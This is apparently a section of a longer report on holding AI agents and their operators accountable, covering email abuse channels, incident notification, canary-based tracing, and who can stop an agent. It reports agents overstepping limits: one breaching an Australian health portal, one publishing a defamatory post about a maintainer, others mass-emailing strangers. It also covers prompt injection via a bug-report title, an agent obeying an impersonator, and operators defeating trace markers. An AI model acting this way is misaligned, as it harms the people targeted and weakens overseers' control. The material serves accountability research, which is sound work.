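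The agent's forty emails would never have led to a penalty like this. Usenet posts were public, so any administrator could count a provider's spam and show the figures to other administrators. Each recipient of the agent's emails sees only one of them, and a provider can't have ignored complaints it never received.

### Abuse mailboxes

Someone with a complaint about a provider's customer can write to abuse@ followed by the provider's domain. This convention is set out in RFC 2142, a proposed internet standard that the engineer Dave Crocker published in May 1997. It lists mailbox names for common functions and assigns "abuse" to complaints about inappropriate public behaviour. The address has to work at the provider's main domain even if its customers use longer names beneath it, so the person complaining doesn't need to know how the provider organises its machines. A complaint about an email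 is most useful if it includes the full headers, the normally hidden lines in which each server that handled the message records its part.

The standard sets no deadline for an answer and no penalty for failing to give one. A week after the UUNET penalty began, Christopher Masto, a network operator, told the NANOG mailing list that AOL's abuse address had rejected a message because the mailbox was full (*spam relaying by the big boys*, 1997). Chip Rosenthal replied that this was a recurring problem and that people usually got round it by writing to a different AOL domain.

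For the agent's forty emails, though, complaining to the abuse desk is the best formal route, because it does not depend on volume. One recipient can report one message, and a person at the desk can read it. If four recipients complain, the desk can see that the messages came from the same account, which none of the recipients could know. But a desk that receives only one complaint, about a polite thank-you note, may reasonably do nothing.

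People who receive unwanted emails from an agent can usually complain to its operator or to the host of its account. The Village's agents had Google Workspace mailboxes and their emails named the project, so a recipient could write to the operator or to Google. Replying to the email is simpler. Guido van Rossum's reply reached the agents directly, and Binksmith changed their instructions soon afterwards. But a reply works only if the agent reports it or the operator reads the mailbox, and a careless operator may not ensure that either happens. The host can limit or suspend the account without the operator's cooperation.

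### Blocklists

Blocklists let many networks refuse the same sender without each having to investigate. Spamhaus, for example, founded in 1998, publishes a list of internet addresses and domains that it considers sources of spam. A mail server that uses the list looks up the address of each machine that connects to it, through the Domain Name System. The lookup takes a fraction of a second, and the server can then refuse to accept the message. Blocklist operators find new sources partly through spam traps, which are addresses that no real person uses and that should therefore receive no mail.

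A listing can also put pressure on a company that only connects the source to the internet. In 2011 Spamhaus asked the Dutch provider A2B to cut off CyberBunker, a hosting company it accused of serving spammers. A2B at first blocked only one address. Spamhaus then listed A2B's entire range of addresses, and A2B dropped CyberBunker but complained to the Dutch police that the listing was extortion.

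The agent's forty emails leave through a large host's servers, which also carry mail for millions of people. No sensible blocklist maintainer would block those servers over forty emails. The maintainer could list the operator's domain instead, but would need evidence. The Village's autumn campaign could have supplied some, since its emails to invented addresses could have bounced or landed in a spam trap. The Christmas email to Pike probably would not have, because it went to his real address.

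It is also debatable whether the Christmas emails count as spam under the industry's definitions. Andrew Bonar, co-founder of emailexpert, a site for email professionals, compares two of them in *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*. He reports that Spamhaus counts any unsolicited bulk email as spam, and he considers the Village emails a textbook example. M3AAWG, an industry group against messaging abuse, puts more weight on deception, such as using lookalike domains or several accounts to get around sending limits. Bonar found no deceptive infrastructure, but argues that the agents' "Law M" routine amounted to simulated engagement, which M3AAWG condemns.

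That last argument is weak, because under Law M the agents only checked their own Sent folders and did not fake anybody's interest in the emails. The emails also count as "bulk" only on a broad reading. Forty letters about forty careers have the same purpose, but a filter that looks for repeated text would find little. Bonar's stronger objections are that the agents had no consent and that no human decided whether to send each email.

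### Authentication and bulk-sender rules

An email's "From" line is easy to forge, so a mail provider that wants to judge senders by their record must first establish who they are. Three technical standards help it do this:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework). The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for it. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
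- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending server adds a cryptographic signature that covers the text and some of the headers. The receiving server fetches the domain's public key and uses it to check that the domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance). The receiving server checks that a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible "From" line. The domain's owner can ask it to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

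Google said in 2023 that unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users had fallen by 75% after it began requiring some form of authentication. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo added stricter rules for bulk senders. Under Google's rules, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must use all three authentication standards and include a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing mail. Google also tells these senders to keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%.

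Authentication proves which domain sent a message, but not that anyone wanted it. The Village emails came from a real Workspace account, and Bonar describes them as using "authenticated, legitimate infrastructure". An agent that sends forty emails a week is far below 5,000 a day. If three of those forty recipients complained, the agent's own complaint rate would be very high, at 7.5%, but Google calculates the rate by domain. If the operator's colleagues sent 10,000 ordinary emails to Gmail users in the same period, the domain's rate would be 0.03%, well within the limit. If the domain sent almost nothing else, Google's dashboard for senders would probably show no rate at all, because it needs a fair amount of mail to calculate one.

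The agent sends little email, varies its text and uses a domain with a good reputation, so it shows none of the usual warning signs and recipients must do the filtering themselves. But DKIM gives them a signed message that they can show to someone else as proof of where it came from.

### Defederation

Mastodon is a social network of thousands of independently run servers that exchange posts. Its administrators have a gentler version of the Usenet system. When someone reports an account on another server, they can forward an anonymous copy of the report to that server's moderators, who can remove the post or suspend the account. If the moderators do nothing, the reporter's own administrator can hide the other server's posts from public timelines or block the server completely, which users call defederation.

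In July 2019 Gab, a social network popular with the far right, moved to a modified version of Mastodon's software. The software is open source, so Mastodon's developers could not forbid this. Instead, the administrators of many servers each blocked Gab. Gab's users could still talk to each other, but not to people on those servers.

A forwarded report would work well against an agent that sent its forty messages from a Mastodon account, because the moderators need only one complaint, can see the message and can suspend the account that sent it. None of this applies to email from the same agent. The nearest equivalent is for a company's mail administrator to reject everything from the operator's domain, which protects only that company's staff. Moltbook does not exchange posts with other forums, so they have no connection to cut.

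### Rules on conduct elsewhere

A platform can also punish its members for what they do elsewhere. In 2020, the live-streaming site Twitch permanently suspended some streamers after many people accused them of sexual abuse. In April 2021, it published a policy on serious offences committed off the site, such as deadly violence, terrorism, membership of a hate group and sexual assault. Twitch opened an email address for reports, hired an outside law firm to help investigate them and said it would act only on evidence it could verify, such as video or police records.

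Acting on what members do elsewhere removes the greatest weakness of flagging, which is that moderators can normally judge only items on their own site. But Twitch deliberately kept its list of off-site offences short, because a site that tried to police everything its members did would need the powers of a court. Forty unwanted thank-you notes are far less serious than the offences on that list.

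An agent forum could adopt a narrower rule, such as a ban on members sending unsolicited bulk email. Violations would be easier to prove than in most of Twitch's cases. A recipient could supply the original message file, and the forum could check its DKIM signature while the signing domain still published the matching key. The signature would identify the domain, but moderators would still have to link it to a forum account. Since a suspended agent would keep its mailbox, the rule would work mainly by deterring operators who wanted to keep their agents' membership.

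### The users who did nothing wrong

The main objection to punishing a network is that most of its users are innocent. Many of UUNET's customers had never sent spam, but Tech Monitor noted that the block cancelled all customers' messages, not just the spam. In 2002 the British broadband service blueyonder was facing a penalty due to start on 16 May. According to The Register's *blueyonder escapes Usenet death row* (2002), blueyonder responded by stopping its own subscribers' posts from spreading to other providers on 10 May, six days before the penalty was due.

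The harm to innocent users also makes the penalty effective. Activists threatened Netcom, another large American provider, in February 1998 and backed down when it acted against spam. In Internet News' *Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam* (1998), Gene Shimshock, Netcom's vice president for marketing, said the company had taken the threat very seriously because many of its 500,000 customers used Usenet. If outsiders could block only the spammers, a provider would have less reason to act against them.

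Defenders of the penalty can reply that doing nothing also harms the innocent people who receive the spam. The provider can tell which customer is responsible, while outsiders often cannot. This defence is reasonable when the provider has had repeated warnings and is the source of much of the problem, as the organisers claimed about UUNET. It would justify little action over forty emails that the host may not have heard about.

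These penalties are also unfair to small hosts. A mail provider won't reject everything from Google, because that would cut its own users off from a large share of the people they write to, but a small host isn't protected in this way. With agents, it is often better to block the operator's own domain. Blocking the Village's domain would have blocked some mail from Sage's staff, who had set the agents to work. But if an agent uses a free webmail account, outsiders can safely block only that address.

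### Telling the people affected

All these arrangements depend on the victim knowing that something has happened. When an agent enters a computer system, the owner may not notice, and the agent's operator may be the only one who can tell them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The company later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

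Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed. It uses Australian time, so it dates the access to 19 June, while most reports, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), give 18 June.

| Date in 2026, Australian Eastern time | Event |
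|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
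| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover what its agent had done and at least another four to tell anyone in Australia. The first delay is easier to excuse, since the review covered billions of test and training runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking before raising an alarm makes some sense, but the portal stayed online with its weakness throughout those four weeks, and someone else could have found it. Services Australia confirmed the problem within four days of opening the email, and could have started in August if OpenAI had told it sooner.

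OpenAI caused further delay by sending its notice to an inbox where members of the public can report security problems. Nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours. That address is normal for an outside researcher who has spotted a weakness, but a company whose own agent has already got in should find a responsible official and make sure that person has the message. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that his colleagues had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The government was also slow. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

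Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. That is the best argument for a duty to notify. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026), but better detection by the government would not help the many smaller organisations that an agent might enter.

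OpenAI says it now gives notice before it fully understands an incident. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had alerted the New South Wales government to a later case within 48 hours. By then, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon said he would support a law requiring such reports.

Australia has moved towards a law requiring AI companies to report incidents but has not passed one. On 12 October the inquiry's committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator and for standards that would require rapid notification, with financial penalties, according to ABC News'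 *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). He also accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review, though on reporting the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reports with a time limit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

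The committee's final report calls for clear reporting deadlines, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Because a company may keep quiet if its own report can be used to punish it, regulators under its proposal could not base a penalty on information that a company had to hand over. They could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. This seems fair, because a regulator cannot punish anyone for an incident it never hears about. Nobody has faced a penalty in the Medicare case. The federal police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

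The planned standards would cover companies that develop the most advanced models. A person who runs an OpenClaw agent at home, or a small organisation like Sage, would apparently have no duty to report under them. Such operators could still tell the people affected, and if the agent used email, its Sent folder lists them. People who received an unwanted thank-you note hardly need an apology by email, so a public statement would be enough. For the false claims about Heifer, however, Sage was in the best position to warn Heifer and to send a correction to each charity that had read them.

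## Tracing an agent to its operator

People need to know who an agent's operator is before they can ask the operator to stop the agent or correct its false claims. Attribution means linking an agent's action to its operator, or at least to the account the operator used. People who receive an unwanted email may know that an AI wrote it, because the sender admits it or the style reveals it. They may even know which model the agent used, but a popular model has many customers, and any of them could be responsible.

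Willison noted that some readers of the thank-you email to Rob Pike blamed Anthropic. They had identified the model but not the operator, although the email also named the AI Village.

### Agents that name no operator

An agent can say openly that it is an AI and still leave the person it emails with nobody to complain to. The security expert Bruce Schneier published two such emails on 2 September 2026 in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One, signed "Tenner", came from a self-described Claude agent with a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Its rules barred it from using its operator's identity, forging documents, getting around identity checks, or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked.

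These are sensible rules against impersonation, but an agent can obey all of them without telling anyone who is responsible for it. Schneier could have replied to the agent. The email also linked to a page on a rented server, so he could have complained to the company that rented it out. That company presumably knows who pays for the server, but it has no obvious reason to tell a stranger.

The other email included a website where Schneier could verify the sender. Such a check can show that one party controls both the website and the email account, but not who that party is. Schneier also cannot be certain that agents wrote the emails on their own. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an AI, Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing.

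### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts from February 2026, describes a more harmful case. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library. An agent called MJ Rathbun, which used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. The agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

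Shambaugh had already identified the author of the attack as an AI agent, probably running on OpenClaw, but he had no idea whom to ask to take the attack down. He complained of "zero traceability". He also estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent.

Another programmer, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in. This nonstop activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, because hardly anyone could keep up that pace for so long. But it cannot show who started the software, or whether that person had asked for the attack. The agent's comments didn't settle these questions either. In one, it wrote both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself.

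Shambaugh asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs, and suggested a way to prove it. The owner would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without revealing the owner's name.

The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" and usually sent it messages of five to ten words. When it told them about comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and did not explain why they kept the agent running for another six days. They had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see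 everything the agent was doing.

The person claiming to be the operator could publish on the agent's blog, so the claim was probably genuine. But Shambaugh put only a 75% chance on the agent having acted without instruction or approval, with 20% on the operator having directed or approved the attack and 5% on a human having posed as an agent. He had found some clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

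Knowing the operator's name would not have shown what the operator told the agent. The best evidence of that would be the prompts, but each model provider handled only part of them. Moltbook may also have had a useful record, because the operator said the agent had spent time there early on, and registering requires an operator's social media account. But someone would first have had to work out which of Moltbook's many accounts belonged to MJ Rathbun.

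### Joining two halves of the evidence

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way for model providers to find the account behind an agent. The victim knows what the agent did and when, but usually not which provider ran its model. The provider has a log of what the model read and wrote, with the time and the customer's account, but cannot see what happened outside its own systems. If someone complains about an unwanted email, the provider therefore has no quick way to find which session, or run of model calls, produced it.

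The proposal involves five parties: the victim, the agent, its operator, the model provider and an authority that acts for the victim. The authority might be the police or a platform's abuse team. Providers would answer only authorities they had approved. Neither the operator nor the agent has to cooperate.

The authority puts a distinctive marker, which the researchers call a canary, into something the agent is about to read. The agent passes the text to its model, so the marker ends up in the provider's log next to the operator's account. Whoever searches the log can then look for that exact marker.

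Suppose an agent emails a charity and asks it to endorse a web tool, and the charity reports this to an approved authority. The tracing could go like this:

1. The authority drafts a reply for the charity: "Thank you. We have filed your message under reference KT-83QX-2071." The code is random and the authority has never used it before.
2. The charity sends the reply at 14:02 and the agent answers at 14:09. The agent must have read the reply between those times, so the authority sets a search window from 14:00 to 14:11, which allows for clocks that disagree slightly.
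3. The authority sends the code and the window to every provider that takes part, because it does not know which one the agent uses.
4. Each provider searches the text its models received in those eleven minutes. One of them finds the code in a session at 14:07 and looks up the account.
5. The provider reviews the match, then either deals with the customer itself or gives the result to the authority for investigation.

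The authority would probably have found MJ Rathbun's operator this way despite the switching between companies, because whichever provider handled the reply would have the code. The authority would only have had to ask that provider for it.

The method works only if the agent reads the reply, as the Village's agents sometimes did. If an agent ignores its inbox, the authority has to leave the marker somewhere the agent is likely to go next, such as a website it visits repeatedly. If the authority guesses wrong, it gets no match, but it doesn't accuse anyone falsely.

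A provider could also search its models' answers for the text of the unwanted email. This search would need no reply and might work after the agent had stopped, as long as the log still existed and the agent had sent the model's text unchanged. Chocron and colleagues' protocol searches only what the models read.

An agent's output can also identify the model it uses. Some developers add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to the text their models generate. Researchers can recognise some models from how they answer chosen questions. Neither method can distinguish between two customers' agents that use the same model, so the marker has to go into the agent and reach the customer's own log.

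Some markers reveal only that an AI is reading. The second agent that wrote to Schneier reported that 257 sites on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites, required a written application to sign up, and that eight of them had added an instruction aimed at bots. On one form, the instruction was to ignore the rest and answer a sum. An applicant who obeys is probably a language model, but the site's administrators learn nothing about the operator because they have no access to the provider's log.

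### Codes and patterns

A reference code works only if it reaches the model intact. Ordinary software can remove or alter it, for example by shortening a long conversation before sending it to the model or by transcribing a phone call incorrectly. The researchers therefore also tested markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. A provider can recognise these with a classifier, a small program trained to detect each pattern.

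Plenty of people sound annoyed on the phone, so a single pattern identifies nobody. The authority instead chooses a secret combination from a longer list. If *K* is the set of chosen patterns and *F* is the set the classifier finds in a session, the provider reports the session when

|*F* ∩ *K*| ≥ *m*

The session must contain at least *m* of the chosen patterns. The conversation tests used a list of 30 patterns, which gives an authority 142,506 possible sets of five. If *m* is below five, a session can still match when some patterns get lost on the way or the classifier misses them. But with a lower *m*, more innocent sessions will also match, because the patterns occur naturally.

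### What the tests found

The researchers tested the method on about 200,000 computer-generated conversations, on real web pages and on an agent that attempted 15 hacking exercises. In the conversations and the exercises, the search found every random code they planted, as long as the operator didn't interfere. On web pages, the result depended on where the code was. In each of the eight best placements, the code survived more than 60% of the time, even when another AI first extracted the page's content.

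Patterns were less reliable. The table gives results for combinations of five patterns. The last two columns show results when a simulated operator tried to defeat the search, first without the list of possible patterns and then with it. The operator never knew the secret combination.

| Setting | Patterns required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found when the operator resisted without the list | Found when the operator had the list |
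|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Of these, conversations are the most similar to email, and an operator who knew the patterns defeated most searches of them. Using a larger combination of patterns helped. When the provider used nine patterns and required four to match, it found 99.4% of marked conversations if nobody interfered and 47% if the operator had the list of patterns. But the researchers spread the patterns over several messages, and a single short reply would have less room for them.

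Resistance also made the agents worse at their work. In separate runs of the hacking exercises with six or seven patterns, resistance by an operator who had the list cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% and from 31% to 9%. In another test, an operator trying to escape every match had to give up 84% of ordinary conversations or 46% of ordinary web pages. That loss might be too much for a fraudster but acceptable to a harasser who cares about one victim.

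The tests used the researchers' own data, so they provide little evidence of how the search would perform on a provider's live logs. The false-match rate for the hacking exercises is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text and may have made detection look better than it is.

### The cost of a search

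The search stays manageable because the provider checks only the sessions active in the narrow time window, not its whole log. In the researchers' benchmark, the time to find a random code grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the text as tokens, the numbered fragments that models process, was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter. The largest run covered 13,000 documents, far fewer than a large provider might have to search, but the provider could divide the work among many machines.

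Searching for patterns takes more computation because the provider has to run a classifier on every session in the window. The provider could reduce this computation by reusing the model's internal signals, as some providers already do for safety checks.

People would then have to review the matches, which could easily cost more than the computing. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches for the one session responsible. The strictest published setting for conversations, six patterns out of nine, had a false-match rate of 0.2%. That would reduce the false matches to about 20, but the search would find only 79% of marked sessions. At the same rate, a million active sessions would produce about 2,000 false matches. The provider ranks the results, so reviewers could start with the strongest, but they would still need other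 evidence before acting against anyone.

A long random code should almost never match by chance, so it makes sense to try a code first, especially when the operator seems careless rather than malicious. The Village's emails were such a case, and Sage had no reason to hide.

### When a trace fails or finds the wrong person

The method fails if the operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because no outside company has a log to search. It still works if a company hosts the open-weight model for its customers. Chocron and colleagues argue that many malicious operators will keep using hosted models because these are convenient and more capable. This is plausible for complicated hacking, but less capable models can also write rude emails.

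Logs also expire. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept prompts and answers from business customers who connected their own software to its models for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and some approved customers could have it keep none. An authority that traces an agent with a fresh marker chooses when the agent reads it, so the trace can work within a few days. Short retention is a bigger problem if the victim discovers the harm late or the operator has already switched the agent off.

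The method also poses a serious privacy problem, because the provider has to search unrelated conversations, even though it does not have to show them to the authority. A government could also misuse the method by putting a marker on a web page about a banned political party and asking providers which customers' agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues would require a legitimate reason for each request, limit how many requests an authority can make and keep records for audit. These safeguards depend on providers refusing improper requests, including those from governments that can punish them for refusing.

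Even a perfect match can lead to the wrong person. In the charity example, if the charity uses an AI assistant that also reads the reply, the search could return the charity's own account. The authority should ask who else had access to the marked text, and the provider should check whether the matching session sent the original email. The account might also belong to a company that sells access to many customers, or to someone whose password was stolen.

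Even a correctly identified operator may not have caused the harm. If prompt injection on a web page redirected the agent, the trace leads to the account of someone who was also a victim. The provider still needs to find the account to stop the agent, but it shouldn't treat the match as proof that the operator intended the harm.

### How Hugging Face's attacker was identified

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, shows how long it can take to identify an agent's operator even when the two companies involved are in contact. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the company's first contact to 17 July, when it asked as an ordinary customer whether the attack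 had affected its data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates that contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff.

At that point OpenAI had the records of its agents and Hugging Face had the evidence of the attack, but neither knew to compare them. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its systems. Investigators traced the activity to an account at a third company where the agents had stored files, and found Hugging Face passwords and keys among them.

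On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also seen the same third-party account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. These matches connected the two cases, and Fortune reports that OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

The stolen credentials served as an accidental marker because they appeared in both companies' records. Finding them took nine days from the start of the main attack, even though OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider and needed no one's permission to search its records. Chocron and colleagues argue that the case supports their protocol. The protocol might have saved several days if Hugging Face had planted a marker while the agents were still active and OpenAI had included its internal test runs in the search. A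 system that covered only paying customers would have missed those runs.

### Identity given in advance

Tracing would be unnecessary if agents carried reliable identification from the start. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running AI system an identifier, along with information about the system for anyone who deals with it. The recipient of an email could then quote its identifier in a complaint, much as a driver can report a number plate without knowing who owns the car. The line naming the AI Village in the email to Pike was an informal version of this, which cost nothing to add and was enough to identify the operator.

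A text label is easy to leave out or forge. Signed web requests solve the forgery problem. The company that runs an agent signs each request the agent sends to a website, and the website checks the signature, much as a mail provider checks the DKIM signature on an email. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, applies this method to agents and other automated visitors. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Amazon added support for signing to a browser it offers to agent developers. The internet services company Cloudflare can check these signatures for the websites it protects.

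A signature of this kind identifies the company but not the customer who gave the agent its task. The website can then contact the company, which can look up the customer from the time and details of the request, so a victim would no longer need to ask every model provider. But the signatures cover visits to websites, so an email from the same agent would carry only the usual domain authentication.

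Websites also have to give honest agents a reason to identify themselves. Tenner complained in an email that there was "no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled", because sites turned it away just as they would an undeclared bot. Websites are free to refuse all bots, and the complaint rests on one agent's account of twenty hours online. But if signing brings no benefit, operators whose agents get in without it will have little reason to start.

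Authenticated delegation addresses a different problem, how to verify that an agent has permission to act for someone. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed linked digital credentials that identify the user, the agent and what the user has allowed the agent to do. A bank could use them to check that a customer had authorised an agent to read statements but not to move money. The proposal builds on OAuth, a system that lets people give one app access to their account on another. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting models to tools, added OAuth-based authorisation in 2025, so parts of this approach are already in use.

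An agent's permissions do not show who caused a particular result. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses an outside tool to obtain sensitive data. A log that records only the last step shows the second agent but not the first. *Auditable Agents* proposes measuring the share of actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain. If they can recover it for 150 of an agent's 200 actions, the score is 75%.

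*SARC* (2026) proposes a fuller record for each action: who requested it, which agent planned it, which carried it out, which tool it used, what authority it had and which rules the system checked. To explain how the false claim about Heifer spread, the record would also have to include what each agent had read, because the claim travelled through a group chat rather than through instructions. Outsiders would have to find the operator before they could ask for such a record.

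In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for comment on how organisations could apply existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents. NIST also started a wider initiative on agent standards that month. The concept paper proposed a project and imposed no obligations. It mainly concerned agents that organisations use in their own systems, which is a different situation from receiving email from a stranger's agent.

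| Method | What it can establish | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, and whom to contact if the record includes an operator | Research proposal; some operators add informal labels |
| Signed web request | Which company's agent service sent the request | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and an Amazon browser for agents; Cloudflare checks signatures |
| Authenticated delegation | Who allowed the agent to act, and within what limits | OAuth is in wide use; the full set of agent credentials is a research proposal |
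| Canary search | Which provider account handled a marked text | Research prototype |

An operator who wants to stay hidden will not volunteer for any of the first three. Shambaugh therefore argues for rules that make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce them. GitHub, for instance, could require every agent account to have a contactable operator on file, without publishing the operator's name. Shambaugh could then have sent the operator his complaint through GitHub on the first day.

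Some operators would evade the registration rule by signing their agents up as people, and GitHub would have to protect another set of personal records. But MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent its own accounts and let it identify itself as an AI, so the rule might well have made that operator traceable.

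## Who can stop an agent

Finding an agent's operator is useful mainly because the operator can switch the agent off. Other parties can also interrupt an agent, some of them without knowing whose it is. For example, the law professor Oren Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion into its systems before it knew where the attack came from.

The power to stop an agent is the practical ability to end its harmful act. If an agent is sending unwanted email, anyone who can prevent the next message from leaving or arriving has some of this power. A recipient can block the sender, but this protects only one inbox. The operator can protect everyone by shutting down the program.

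Perez separates the ability to stop a system from the authority to do so. A court may have the authority to order a mailbox closed, but it needs someone else to close it. A burglar who steals the operator's computer stops the agent without having the authority to do so. The ability to stop an agent is also not enough to establish blame for what it does. For example, the AI Village's thank-you emails are not Google's fault merely because Google could have closed the mailboxes at any time in December 2025.

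Ordinary measures can stop an agent because, as Perez points out, the model cannot send anything without the program that holds the password. Revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection stops its email, whatever the model writes next. Stopping an agent is still difficult because different parties control the model, the program, the computer and the account.

### What each party can cut off

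The speeds in this table are rough estimates for an agent that sends unwanted email.

| Party | What it can cut off | What it must know first | How fast it can act | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The goal, the passwords and the program | That the agent is causing harm | Seconds at the machine, perhaps hours from elsewhere | Nothing, if the operator shuts down every part |
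| Model provider | Model calls from one account | Which account the agent uses | Seconds after deciding | Continue on another company's model or a local one |
| Computer host | The rented machine | Which machine runs the agent | Minutes after deciding | Run on another machine, if the operator has a copy |
| Sending mail provider | The mailbox | That the email is unwanted | At once for automatic limits, days for complaints | Use another mailbox or website forms |
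| Recipient's mail provider | Delivery to its own users | The sender or a pattern in the messages | Seconds for a filter | Write to people who use other providers |
| Home platform | The agent's account there | That the agent broke a rule | Minutes to days | Everything it does elsewhere |
| Recipient | Delivery to one inbox | The sender's address | Seconds | Write to everyone else |
| Court or regulator | Nothing directly, but it can order others to act | Who can carry out the order, and why they should | Usually weeks, sometimes hours | Anything the order does not cover |

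The operator has the most complete power to stop an agent, but only if the stop covers the agent's future work as well as its current task. If an operator cancels one batch of emails but leaves an OpenClaw agent running, the agent may start another batch the next time its timer runs.

Model providers could stop a large share of commercial agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But nine of the 30 let users choose between models from different companies, so an operator who loses one account can switch to another model in the settings and keep the same mailbox, instructions and list of recipients.

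A model provider has more power to stop an agent if it also runs the computer the agent works on. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI can stop both the model calls and the program. When a person rents a server for an OpenClaw agent, the hosting company is separate from the model provider and can switch off the server without knowing anything about the model. But people who receive the agent's emails may struggle to find that company. For example, an email written in Gmail's web interface normally carries the addresses of Google's servers, not the address of the machine where the agent is working.

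The owner of a computer may not know that it is running an agent. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began when someone hid an instruction in the title of a bug report. The attack installed the agent OpenClaw on thousands of systems without their owners' consent. The owners could have removed it in minutes if they had known it was there.

Recipients can ask the agent to stop, as Guido van Rossum did with a one-word reply. This works only if the agent obeys strangers, which creates other dangers. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. An agent should therefore stop emailing any recipient who asks it to, but accept orders about its files, passwords or operation only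 from someone whose identity the software has checked.

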